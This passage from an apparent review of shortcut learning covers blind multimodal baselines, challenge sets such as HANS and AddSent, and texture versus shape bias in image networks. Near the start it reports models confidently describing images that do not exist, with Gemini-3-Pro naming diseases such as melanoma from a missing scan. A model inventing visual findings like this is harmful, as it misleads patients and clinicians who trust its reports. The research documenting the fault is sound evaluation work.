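| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 65.5% / 43.9% | 65.9% / 49.2% | 77.8% / 37.9% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 61.5% / 43.8% | 63.5% / 44.9% | 68.8% / 32.1% |

All nine scores without images are well above guessing. By these counts, Gemini-3-Pro scored 38% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 40 points with them, and it scored 32% on MicroVQA without images and gained 37 points with them. This contradicts Asadi and colleagues' claim that every model scored more without images than the images added. If we subtract the guessing rate from the scores with and without images, GPT-5.1 kept 45% of its performance on MMMU-Pro when the images were removed, and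 Gemini-3-Pro kept 35%.

The models rarely pointed out that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from a nonexistent scan or skin photograph, it called the picture normal less often than it named a disease, including melanoma and heart attack. This is a serious fault in a medical tool because an upload can fail without anyone noticing.

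To find out how well the models use images, Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained. The three models scored between 67% and 73% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions when given the images, so they were clearly using them. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, they scored between 15% and 23%, about what guessing would give.

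The MicroVQA result is less damning than it looks because this filter, like the "hard" sets in language inference, favours questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the guessing rate, perhaps because it often chose the answer the text suggested even when it had the image. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the three models.

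Benchmark builders can avoid much of the problem. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, scored between 1% and 9% when the image was missing. The Polish benchmark in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) tests every model once without the image and once without the question, so it measures both kinds of clue from the start.

### Telling artifacts, memory and inference apart

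A model can succeed on partial input in at least three ways, only the first of which is a shortcut. It may have learned an artifact of the dataset, memorized the answers to test items that appeared in its pretraining data, or learned enough about the subject to infer what is missing.

One way to isolate artifacts is to train a model with little knowledge of the world on the partial input. Balepur and colleagues (2024) did this with T5, an older and smaller language model. Trained on the options alone, T5 reached 72.1% accuracy on HellaSwag but stayed close to the baseline of always choosing the most common answer letter on ARC. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so T5 could probably tell them apart by style. ARC's options gave T5 little to learn, so the large models' success there must have come from what they had already learned.

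The same method found an extreme case in Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh's *PragMatch* (2026), a benchmark for recognising when a caption is sarcastic about its picture. A text classifier trained on the captions alone got 99.6% right, partly because the sarcastic captions came from social media and language models wrote the rest. Four open vision-language models with no training on the benchmark were given the pictures too, and the best scored 74.2% on a version where guessing gives 50%. A caption's wording can predict the label almost perfectly and still be of limited use to a model that hasn't been trained to connect the two.

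Asadi and colleagues applied the method to medicine. They trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out a year before the benchmark existed, so it could not have memorised the test. This shows that ReXVQA is badly flawed as a measure of X-ray reading, but not that the leading models ignore X-rays, since unlike the text-only model they had not been trained on half a million of its questions.

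Many newer benchmarks have no training data, only a test set. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore recommend that designers divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them and score it on the fifth, and repeat this until they have scored every part. They then compare the result with what the same model scored before training:

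Δ = score after training on the other parts − score before training

What the model had learned earlier affects both scores equally and cancels out, so Δ measures what it learned from regularities in the test itself. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B without images.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
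| MMStar (questions chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The large gains are on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions come from templates. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2", which was also the most common answer to "How many" questions in the first VQA dataset ten years earlier. Models can learn such patterns without seeing the test. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions from the same templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so nearly all of the apparent progress in spatial understanding did not require the video.

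Training on the test hardly helped on MMMU, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute that score mostly to knowledge from pretraining. They are probably right, but their method cannot distinguish knowledge of chemistry or art history from memory of the MMMU questions, because both were present before the extra training and cancel out when results from before and after it are compared.

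Memorisation needs a separate test. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues gave their models the question with four blank options, or with the correct answer printed four times, and asked for the letter. Only a model that remembers the item can do this better than chance, and the models barely managed it in a single case. The test would miss a model that had seen the items with the options in a different order, or that remembered the answer but not its letter. Questions written after a model's training are better evidence, as in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study of language inference. Asadi and colleagues found a hint that their models were familiar with the benchmark, since naming it in the prompt raised their blind scores significantly.

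The remaining explanation is that models infer the missing question from the options. To test this, Balepur and colleagues had models write a plausible question for the options and then answer it, which worked about as well as answering directly. The researchers also examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question for an ARC item and then chose the correct option. In 42% of these cases, its question meant the same as the original. None matched it word for word, which counts against simple recall.

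The 2025 study looked for the same ability in the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements and guessed what the question was. On ARC, these guesses matched the original question 83% of the time when the model chose the right answer and 9% when it chose a wrong one. The models also used weak strategies, such as picking 1.5 from a list because it was the "messiest" number, but more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but in this case it passed several checks. In one, the researchers planted duplicate options to see whether the models would mention them or change their answer.

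One ARC item shows how a trick and a sensible guess can lead to the same answer. The question is which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, an equally good answer, Gemini chose the glass bottle.

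## Test sentences designed to break a suspected shortcut

A challenge set directly tests whether a model relies on a clue when it has the whole item, which partial-input baselines cannot show. Researchers state a rule that the model may be following, write complete items on which that rule gives the wrong answer, and compare the model's score on them with its score on ordinary items. Pfungst did much the same when he deliberately gave Hans a misleading cue.

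A model that cannot handle the new items should score at about chance, but one that follows the suspected shortcut should score lower, because the shortcut keeps leading it to the wrong answer. Scores near zero are therefore better evidence of a particular shortcut than scores near chance.

### A decoy at the end of the passage

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that models answered SQuAD questions by finding a sentence that shared words with the question and picking out a phrase of the right type, such as a name or date. One passage says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. BiDAF, a leading network at the time, correctly answered "John Elway". When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to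 the end of the passage, BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

A program drafted these decoys. It replaced some of the question's words with antonyms or related words so that the decoy could not answer the question, added a made-up answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. Online workers corrected the grammar and threw out any decoy that contradicted the real answer.

This left up to five decoys per question. The main version, AddSent, used whichever decoy made the model's answer worst, and the average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because counting only the worst of several attempts lowers the score of anyone who makes occasional slips. A second version, AddOneSent, gives a fairer comparison because it picked a decoy at random. There, the models lost about 29 points on average and people lost 3.4.

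The wrong answers also fit the suspected rule. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely failed on AddSent, they took their answer from the decoy sentence 96.6% of the time, so the passage's extra length does not explain the errors.

Retraining did not remove the weakness. After training on passages with decoys, BiDAF scored 70.4 on AddSent, up from 34.8. Jia and Liang then moved the decoys to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, and the retrained network scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake names.

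Newer models did better. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, compared the 2017 model with the best ordinary SQuAD score against two later pretrained ones:

| Model | Year | Ordinary SQuAD (F1) | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The table slightly exaggerates the progress, since another 2017 model, Mnemonic Reader, had already scored 46.6 on AddSent. XLNet still lost 20 points to the decoys, but ReasoNet had lost 42. Despite this improvement, researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about deep learning in general.

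Bowman found the same delay in a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None tested a model released after summer 2019, and five tested only BERT. Readers of that literature would compare the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones, and Bowman thought this would leave the field unprepared for the effects of better systems.

### Three rules about overlapping words

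*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set for natural language inference (NLI). It targets three rules for answering "entailment", each of which applies whenever the hypothesis repeats the premise in a certain way.

| Rule | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Rule is right | Rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
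| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

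These rules work well on MultiNLI's training set, which the models learned from. The lexical overlap rule is right for 2,158 examples and wrong for 261, which makes it 89% accurate where it applies. The other two rules are about 95% accurate. Even the exceptions are weak evidence against the rules, because about half of them have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A network could handle those with an extra rule about negation.

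HANS contains 30,000 items generated from 30 templates. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the items. The sentences describe doctors, actors and judges doing things that any of them might do to the others, so a model cannot get the answer by judging which event is more plausible.

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, the benchmark it was trained on. On HANS it scored between 95% and 99% on items where the rules gave the right answer. On items where the rules gave the wrong answer, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent, while guessing would score 50%. Three older networks scored 11% or less for each rule on these items. BERT got every item wrong in which the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object.

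HANS is hard for people too. Online workers averaged 76% accuracy, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 of 200 who failed a control question, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise (75% and 77%), so they were not using the shortcuts that HANS tests for.

McCoy and colleagues blamed the training data more than the network. Another researcher had already shown that the same version of BERT could match verbs with their subjects, so it probably had the grammatical information it needed but had not learned to apply it to inference. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates, about 8% the size of MultiNLI's training set, it scored 100% on every part of HANS.

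To test whether BERT had just memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some types of item left out of the training data. BERT scored 100% on subject-object swaps without having trained on them. But when the only passive sentences in the added examples had hypotheses that did not follow, BERT rejected every passive hypothesis that did follow, although it had got all of these right before the extra training. As with BiDAF, the extra training had replaced one shortcut with another. On a separate set of short comparisons (such as whether one animal is nastier than another), BERT's accuracy on items where the overlap rule fails rose from 28% to 73%, but on longer comparisons it rose only from 26% to 33%.

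The extra examples may not be necessary. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, report that BERT does significantly better on HANS if it trains on MultiNLI for more than ten passes instead of the usual three. This suggests that MultiNLI already contains some of the evidence against the rules, but that BERT doesn't use it in a short training run.

### An argument test with balanced words

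Performance collapsed most clearly on a test of everyday arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to a conclusion. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The model must choose between the warrants "other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "all other search engines redirect to Google".

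*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, concluded from the poor results of early networks that it "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases". Two years later, Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT scored 77% in the best of 20 training runs, compared with 80% for people without training in the task. They doubted that BERT knew enough about the world to do this, and looked for clue words. For each word, they calculated two quantities:

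coverage = items where only one warrant contains the word / all items

productivity = items where that warrant is correct / items where only one warrant contains the word

The strongest clue was "not", with 64% coverage and 61% productivity. Its productivity was only 52% in the test items, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's score. Other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", also carried some information. BERT reached 71% when given only the warrants.

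Niven and Kao accounted for the remaining six points by adding two gains over showing BERT the warrants alone, four points from including the reason and two from including the claim. This is weak evidence, because both gains come from comparing the best run in each condition. In the median run, including either the reason or the claim lowered the score.

Their second experiment is much more convincing. The original designers had written each wrong warrant so that it would support the opposite claim. For example, if all other search engines redirect to Google, being free not to use it means little, and Google looks like a harmful monopoly. So Niven and Kao could add a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. Each warrant is then right once and wrong once, so any rule based only on the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT's best run scored 53% and its median run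 50.5%.

Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The fall to chance supports that conclusion about these versions of BERT, which had trained on only 1,210 arguments whose wording gave away many of the answers, but it does not show what BERT could learn from better examples. BERT did score above chance after also training on negated items, though Niven and Kao attribute this to word patterns that linked claims with warrants.

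### Small edits to existing items

A challenge set requires someone to guess the shortcut in advance. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to avoid this in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts, usually the people who built the dataset, edit existing test items just enough to change the correct answer. Most of the original clues, whatever they are, stay in place and now point to the wrong answer. For example, one item says that Colonel Collins followed a normal progression "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" and asks which event came first. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the answer.

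They did this for ten datasets, and leading models did worse on the edited items in all ten. Here are five of the datasets, with the share of cases in which the model got the original and every edited version right.

| Dataset | Model | Original items | Edited items | All versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
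| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 (statements about two photographs) | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| MC-TACO (how long or how often things happen) | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, with nobody answering items they had edited. Their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edits had not simply made the items harder.

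The last column is less alarming than it looks. If BERT's errors on original and edited film reviews were unrelated, it would get both right in 0.938 × 0.842 = 79% of cases, close to the 77.8% observed. The edits reverse the verdict, so a model unaffected by them would have got only about 6% of the edited reviews right. BERT got 84% right, which means it detected most of the changes.

Gardner and colleagues point out that a good score would not have been conclusive either, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits.

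### Tests made from a model's mistakes

Gardner and colleagues wrote their edits without checking how a model answered them, so that the test would not target one model's quirks. ANLI's writers instead tried to fool a particular model, and the hypotheses that succeeded were kept once other people had confirmed the labels.

Bowman argues that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Anyone can make an imperfect model score zero by building a test from its mistakes, and similar models will also do badly on that test. A careful person could also score zero, since people often disagree about NLI labels and a test could include only the items on which that person differs from the majority.

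This objection applies fully to ANLI and partly to AddSent, which used the decoy that hurt each model most. It does not apply to AddOneSent, HANS, the balanced argument test or the contrast sets, because none of these selected items based on whether a model got them wrong.

How well later models appear to perform depends heavily on the test. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six open models, the largest being Llama 3.1 405B. None scored above 70% on the hardest part of ANLI, while the best reached 80–90% on some other NLI benchmarks. The researchers also examined 40 of the largest model's errors on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity about the right label in every one.

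### Large language models on HANS

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested large language models on HANS items without training them further. The table shows the scores on items where the rules give the wrong answer. The first row gives McCoy and colleagues' result for BERT.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI | 16% | 4% | 16% |
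| Llama-2-13B | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Gemini-Pro | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 clearly did not follow the lexical overlap rule, and it got most of the other items right too. Llama-2-13B followed the subsequence and constituent rules about as closely as BERT had.

Scores also depended on the prompt. Asking Llama-2-13B to reason step by step raised its scores on these items to between 42% and 75%, but lowered them on items where the rules are right from at least 96% to between 53% and 60%. The model had become less likely to answer "entailment" but was still unreliable. Adding three ordinary examples from MultiNLI to the prompt for Llama-2-70B was enough to bring the shortcut back, and the model scored almost 100% where the rules are right and less than 4% where they are wrong.

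In the newest HANS result for a large general-purpose model, Min and colleagues report that GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 82%, compared with 76% for online workers and 97% for linguists. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain scores like this, at least if other companies' training data resemble Meta's, in which Madaan and colleagues found almost no trace of HANS.

Min and colleagues also found that a HANS score can rise without the model improving. When they added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o rose to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MultiNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, so the model rejected more hypotheses of every kind. This raises the HANS score because rejecting the hypothesis is the correct answer to all of its difficult items. HANS scores therefore mean little without scores on ordinary items.

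There appears to be no published HANS score for any of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The delay Bowman complained of has grown longer. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding shortcuts automatically, but still tests it on BERT, which is now eight years old. Without the method, BERT scored 9.5% on the lexical overlap items where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

Results from related tests on newer models are mixed. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models, including Qwen2.5-72B, tended to do better on inference items whose two sentences were more alike. The models may still use overlap as a clue, but similar sentences may also just be easier to compare.

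*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested for a different shortcut, judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. Six of the 14 models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.6%. Two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, gave answers that matched believability more often than validity.

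## Texture and shape in image recognition

Researchers built challenge sets for images as well as sentences. They suspected that networks were using texture, the surface pattern of fur, skin or brick, as a shortcut. The suspicion came from experiments in which people recognised noisy photographs much more reliably than neural networks did. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the researchers asked which property of a picture changes most when they add a little noise. Texture seemed the obvious answer, since an object's outline survives a lot of noise.

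The suspicion contradicted the usual account of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design for image recognition at the time. In that account, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this account by making pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another.

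### A cat with the skin of an elephant

They made the pictures by style transfer, a method that Gatys and colleagues had published in 2016. A program takes a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin, and adjusts the pixels of a third picture until a trained network responds to it in two required ways. In each place, the responses must resemble those to the cat photograph, which preserves the cat's contours. The picture must also match the elephant skin on a summary of which features occur together:

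G(i, j) = sum over all positions k of F(i, k) × F(j, k)

Here F(i, k) is the response of the network's filter i at position k. Because the sum runs over the whole picture, G records that wrinkles and grey patches occur together, but not where. The result is a picture of a cat covered in elephant skin.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories, including cats, elephants, bottles, clocks and cars. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly when shown separately. The networks had trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Ten people also saw each picture for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer.

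The measure, called shape bias, uses only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

For one cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", and no kind of cat was among its top three.

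Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the test and reported shape and texture choices separately. Their ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of the pictures and the texture in 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%. It named neither in the other 39.9%, which the measure excludes. Many of the pictures were hard for people too.

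### How far small patches go

A network can classify images by texture alone only if texture is enough to tell the categories apart. Brendel and Bethge tested this with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that process an image only in small windows and cannot use the windows' relative positions. A BagNet is thus a kind of partial-input baseline. The smallest windows were 9 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide, so each covered less than 0.2% of the picture.

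The middle column below shows how often a network's five best guesses on ImageNet included the correct label. Random guessing would give 0.5%.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (whole image) | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 70.0% | 10.0% |

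A high ImageNet score therefore requires very little knowledge of how the parts of an object fit together. Like the hypothesis-only scores in language inference, this result shows that the clue is available, but not that ResNet-50 depends on it.

The last column comes from a dataset that Geirhos and colleagues built to make texture useless as a clue. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, so a lemur might have the brushstrokes of a seascape. The label still matched the lemur's shape but not its texture. The BagNets did much worse on these pictures, while the full network lost only 14 points.

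Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The researchers used different style-transfer methods for the training and test pictures, so the network had not just adapted to the quirks of one program. The retrained network also scored 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while a network trained only on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on the stylized ones. That comparison somewhat favors the retrained network, because its training started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

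A version trained on both datasets and then again on ImageNet did slightly better than the original on ImageNet (76.7% accuracy against 76.1%, counting only the top guess). It was also better at locating objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, the benchmark with the tagged horses. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias came from ImageNet, not the network's design. They suggested that standard networks may be taking a "shortcut", since a network that can succeed with textures needs to learn little else.

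### Where the preference comes from

Hermann and colleagues investigated the cause further, first testing whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. One test used large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from little S's. They trained one copy each of AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name the large letter, and another copy of each to name the small one. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones.

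Hermann and colleagues then examined data augmentation, the routine practice of altering training pictures to add variety. The standard method crops each photograph at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area. Such a small crop usually cuts off an animal's outline but leaves plenty of its fur. They used larger crops, varied the colours, blurred the pictures and added noise, which makes fine surface detail less reliable. Each row below adds one change to those above it.

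| ResNet-50 training | Chose shape | Chose texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent alterations | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
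| + longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

By the last row, the network's answers matched the shape more often than the texture, though it was trained on no stylized pictures. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches also rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

The training objective mattered less. Hermann and colleagues had wondered whether ImageNet's labels caused the texture bias, since distinguishing its many dog breeds requires attention to their coats, so they tested networks that had learned their features without labels. A network trained with one such method, SimCLR, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for a similar network trained with labels. But SimCLR also uses strong augmentation, and a network trained with labels and the same augmentation reached 40.4%.

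The last column of the table shows that the preference for shape reduced ImageNet accuracy by more than five points, so texture was evidently helping the network with the task its designers had set. This makes texture a less clear-cut shortcut than the copyright tag on the horse photographs. The tag had nothing to do with horses, whereas wrinkled grey skin is a real property of elephants and a sensible cue when part of the animal is hidden. Relying on skin texture counts as a shortcut only if we wanted the network to recognise elephants by their shape.

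### Preference and ability

A forced choice between shape and texture shows which cue a network favours when the two disagree, but not whether it could use the other. People chose the texture in only 4% of their shape-or-texture answers, yet they recognised nearly all the textures when they saw them alone, so the 4% does not mean that they cannot recognise elephant skin. Likewise, ResNet-50 chose the shape in only 22% of its shape-or-texture answers, but this does not show that it cannot recognise the shape of a cat.

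Hermann and colleagues found direct evidence that the networks contained information about shape that they did not use. They froze two trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to the activity of their late layers to identify the shape in the conflicting pictures. The classifier was correct 77.9% of the time for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50, compared with 6.25% by chance. The networks' own outputs had matched the shape in fewer than a fifth of the pictures. Some of the shape information may be about parts, such as an ear or a wheel, rather than the whole outline.

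Shape bias is also a ratio, so it can rise without any improvement in recognising shapes. One of the label-free methods trains a network to work out how far a picture has been rotated. ResNet-50 trained this way chose the shape in 14.2% of the pictures, hardly more than the 13.5% after training with labels. Its shape bias still rose from 21.9% to 32.3%, mainly because it had become worse at recognising textures, with texture choices falling from 48.2% to 29.8%. By contrast, the share of shape choices more than tripled in the last row of the augmentation table.

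Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also criticise the pictures themselves. The "textures" often contain pieces of shape. A bottle texture, for instance, shows many bottles side by side. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so it fills the picture while the shape appears only once. This gives an advantage to any network that adds up evidence from all over the image. Finally, the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

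The objection about the background cannot be the whole explanation. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* tested VGG-19, a relative of VGG-16, on the silhouettes of 40 objects, each filled with the surface of a different object. The network's top label matched the shape for only 5 of the 40, and the correct shape label ranked 209th on average. The network used shape more for tools and other rigid objects than for animals.

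### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a test of how much accuracy a network loses when one kind of information is missing. They altered 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories in four ways. They cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, then did the same with a 6 × 6 grid to also break up smaller parts, such as heads and wheels. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by turning the photographs grey. Twenty people took the same test, this time clicking on words instead of icons.

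The table shows the share of its normal accuracy that each kept.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed surfaces | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

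Shuffling preserves textures such as fur, so a network that relied only on texture should have lost little accuracy in the second column. ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy in that column, but only about a fifth when the surfaces were smooth. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, not on texture.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second, because the alterations were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information in the photographs, while the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy with half of the texture intact may still depend heavily on texture. Shuffling also creates sharp false edges between the pieces, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues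 acknowledge both limits, and add that some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways, which may have prepared the newer networks for the test.

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with an object's global shape, and Burgert and colleagues also found that older networks depended heavily on local detail, but the two groups disagree about what to call that detail. A window 33 pixels wide can hold a patch of fur or an eye, and BagNets could use either.

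People can prefer a cue without depending heavily on it. They almost always chose shape over texture when the two conflicted, but they lost only 3.5% of their accuracy when the overall shape was broken into nine shuffled pieces. An ordinary photograph contains several cues that are each enough to identify the object, so viewers can do without the one they normally trust most.

The cues a network depends on also vary with the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, smoothing out texture reduced its performance much more than it did with everyday photographs. Fields and residential areas have no typical outline, so texture is a good way to recognise them. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, which carries diagnostic information in stained tissue and skin.

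### Larger models

Hermann and colleagues had already found that, among 16 networks with high ImageNet scores, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. The trend continued in much larger models. ViT-22B, a Google image model with 22 billion parameters, reached a shape bias of 87% in 2023. That year, Jaini and colleagues turned Imagen, a Google model that generates pictures from text, into a classifier. They added noise to a test picture, had the model remove it once for each possible label, and chose the label that gave the best reconstruction. Imagen's shape bias was 99%, slightly above the human figure.

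These results refute the claim that neural networks in general rely more on texture than on shape. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, also came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' test, with losses within about three percentage points of human losses for every alteration. The cause is hard to isolate because CLIP differs from ResNet-50 in design, amount of training data, and use of captions.

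In models that answer questions about pictures, Gavrikov and colleagues moved shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording of the prompt. The model's weights and the pictures stayed the same, so what the model had learned to see cannot explain the difference. A single shape-bias figure for such a model partly measures how it interprets an ambiguous question. People would presumably also choose differently if they were asked what the object was made of instead of what it was.

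A high shape bias does not show that a model is good at recognising shapes. Burgert and colleagues cite research that found neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well a network performed on unfamiliar images. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test, using pairs of pictures made from the same patches arranged to show different objects. As with the paired photographs in VQA v2, a model that ignores the relevant information must get at least one of the two wrong.

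### Recognition from the outline alone

In September 2026 several newspapers reported that AI had serious weaknesses in recognising shapes. They were covering a study in *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University, who compared people with more than 200 neural networks of many designs and training methods. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into solid black silhouettes and others into patches of texture, such as fur without an outline. They filled a further set with many small objects, which kept their inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

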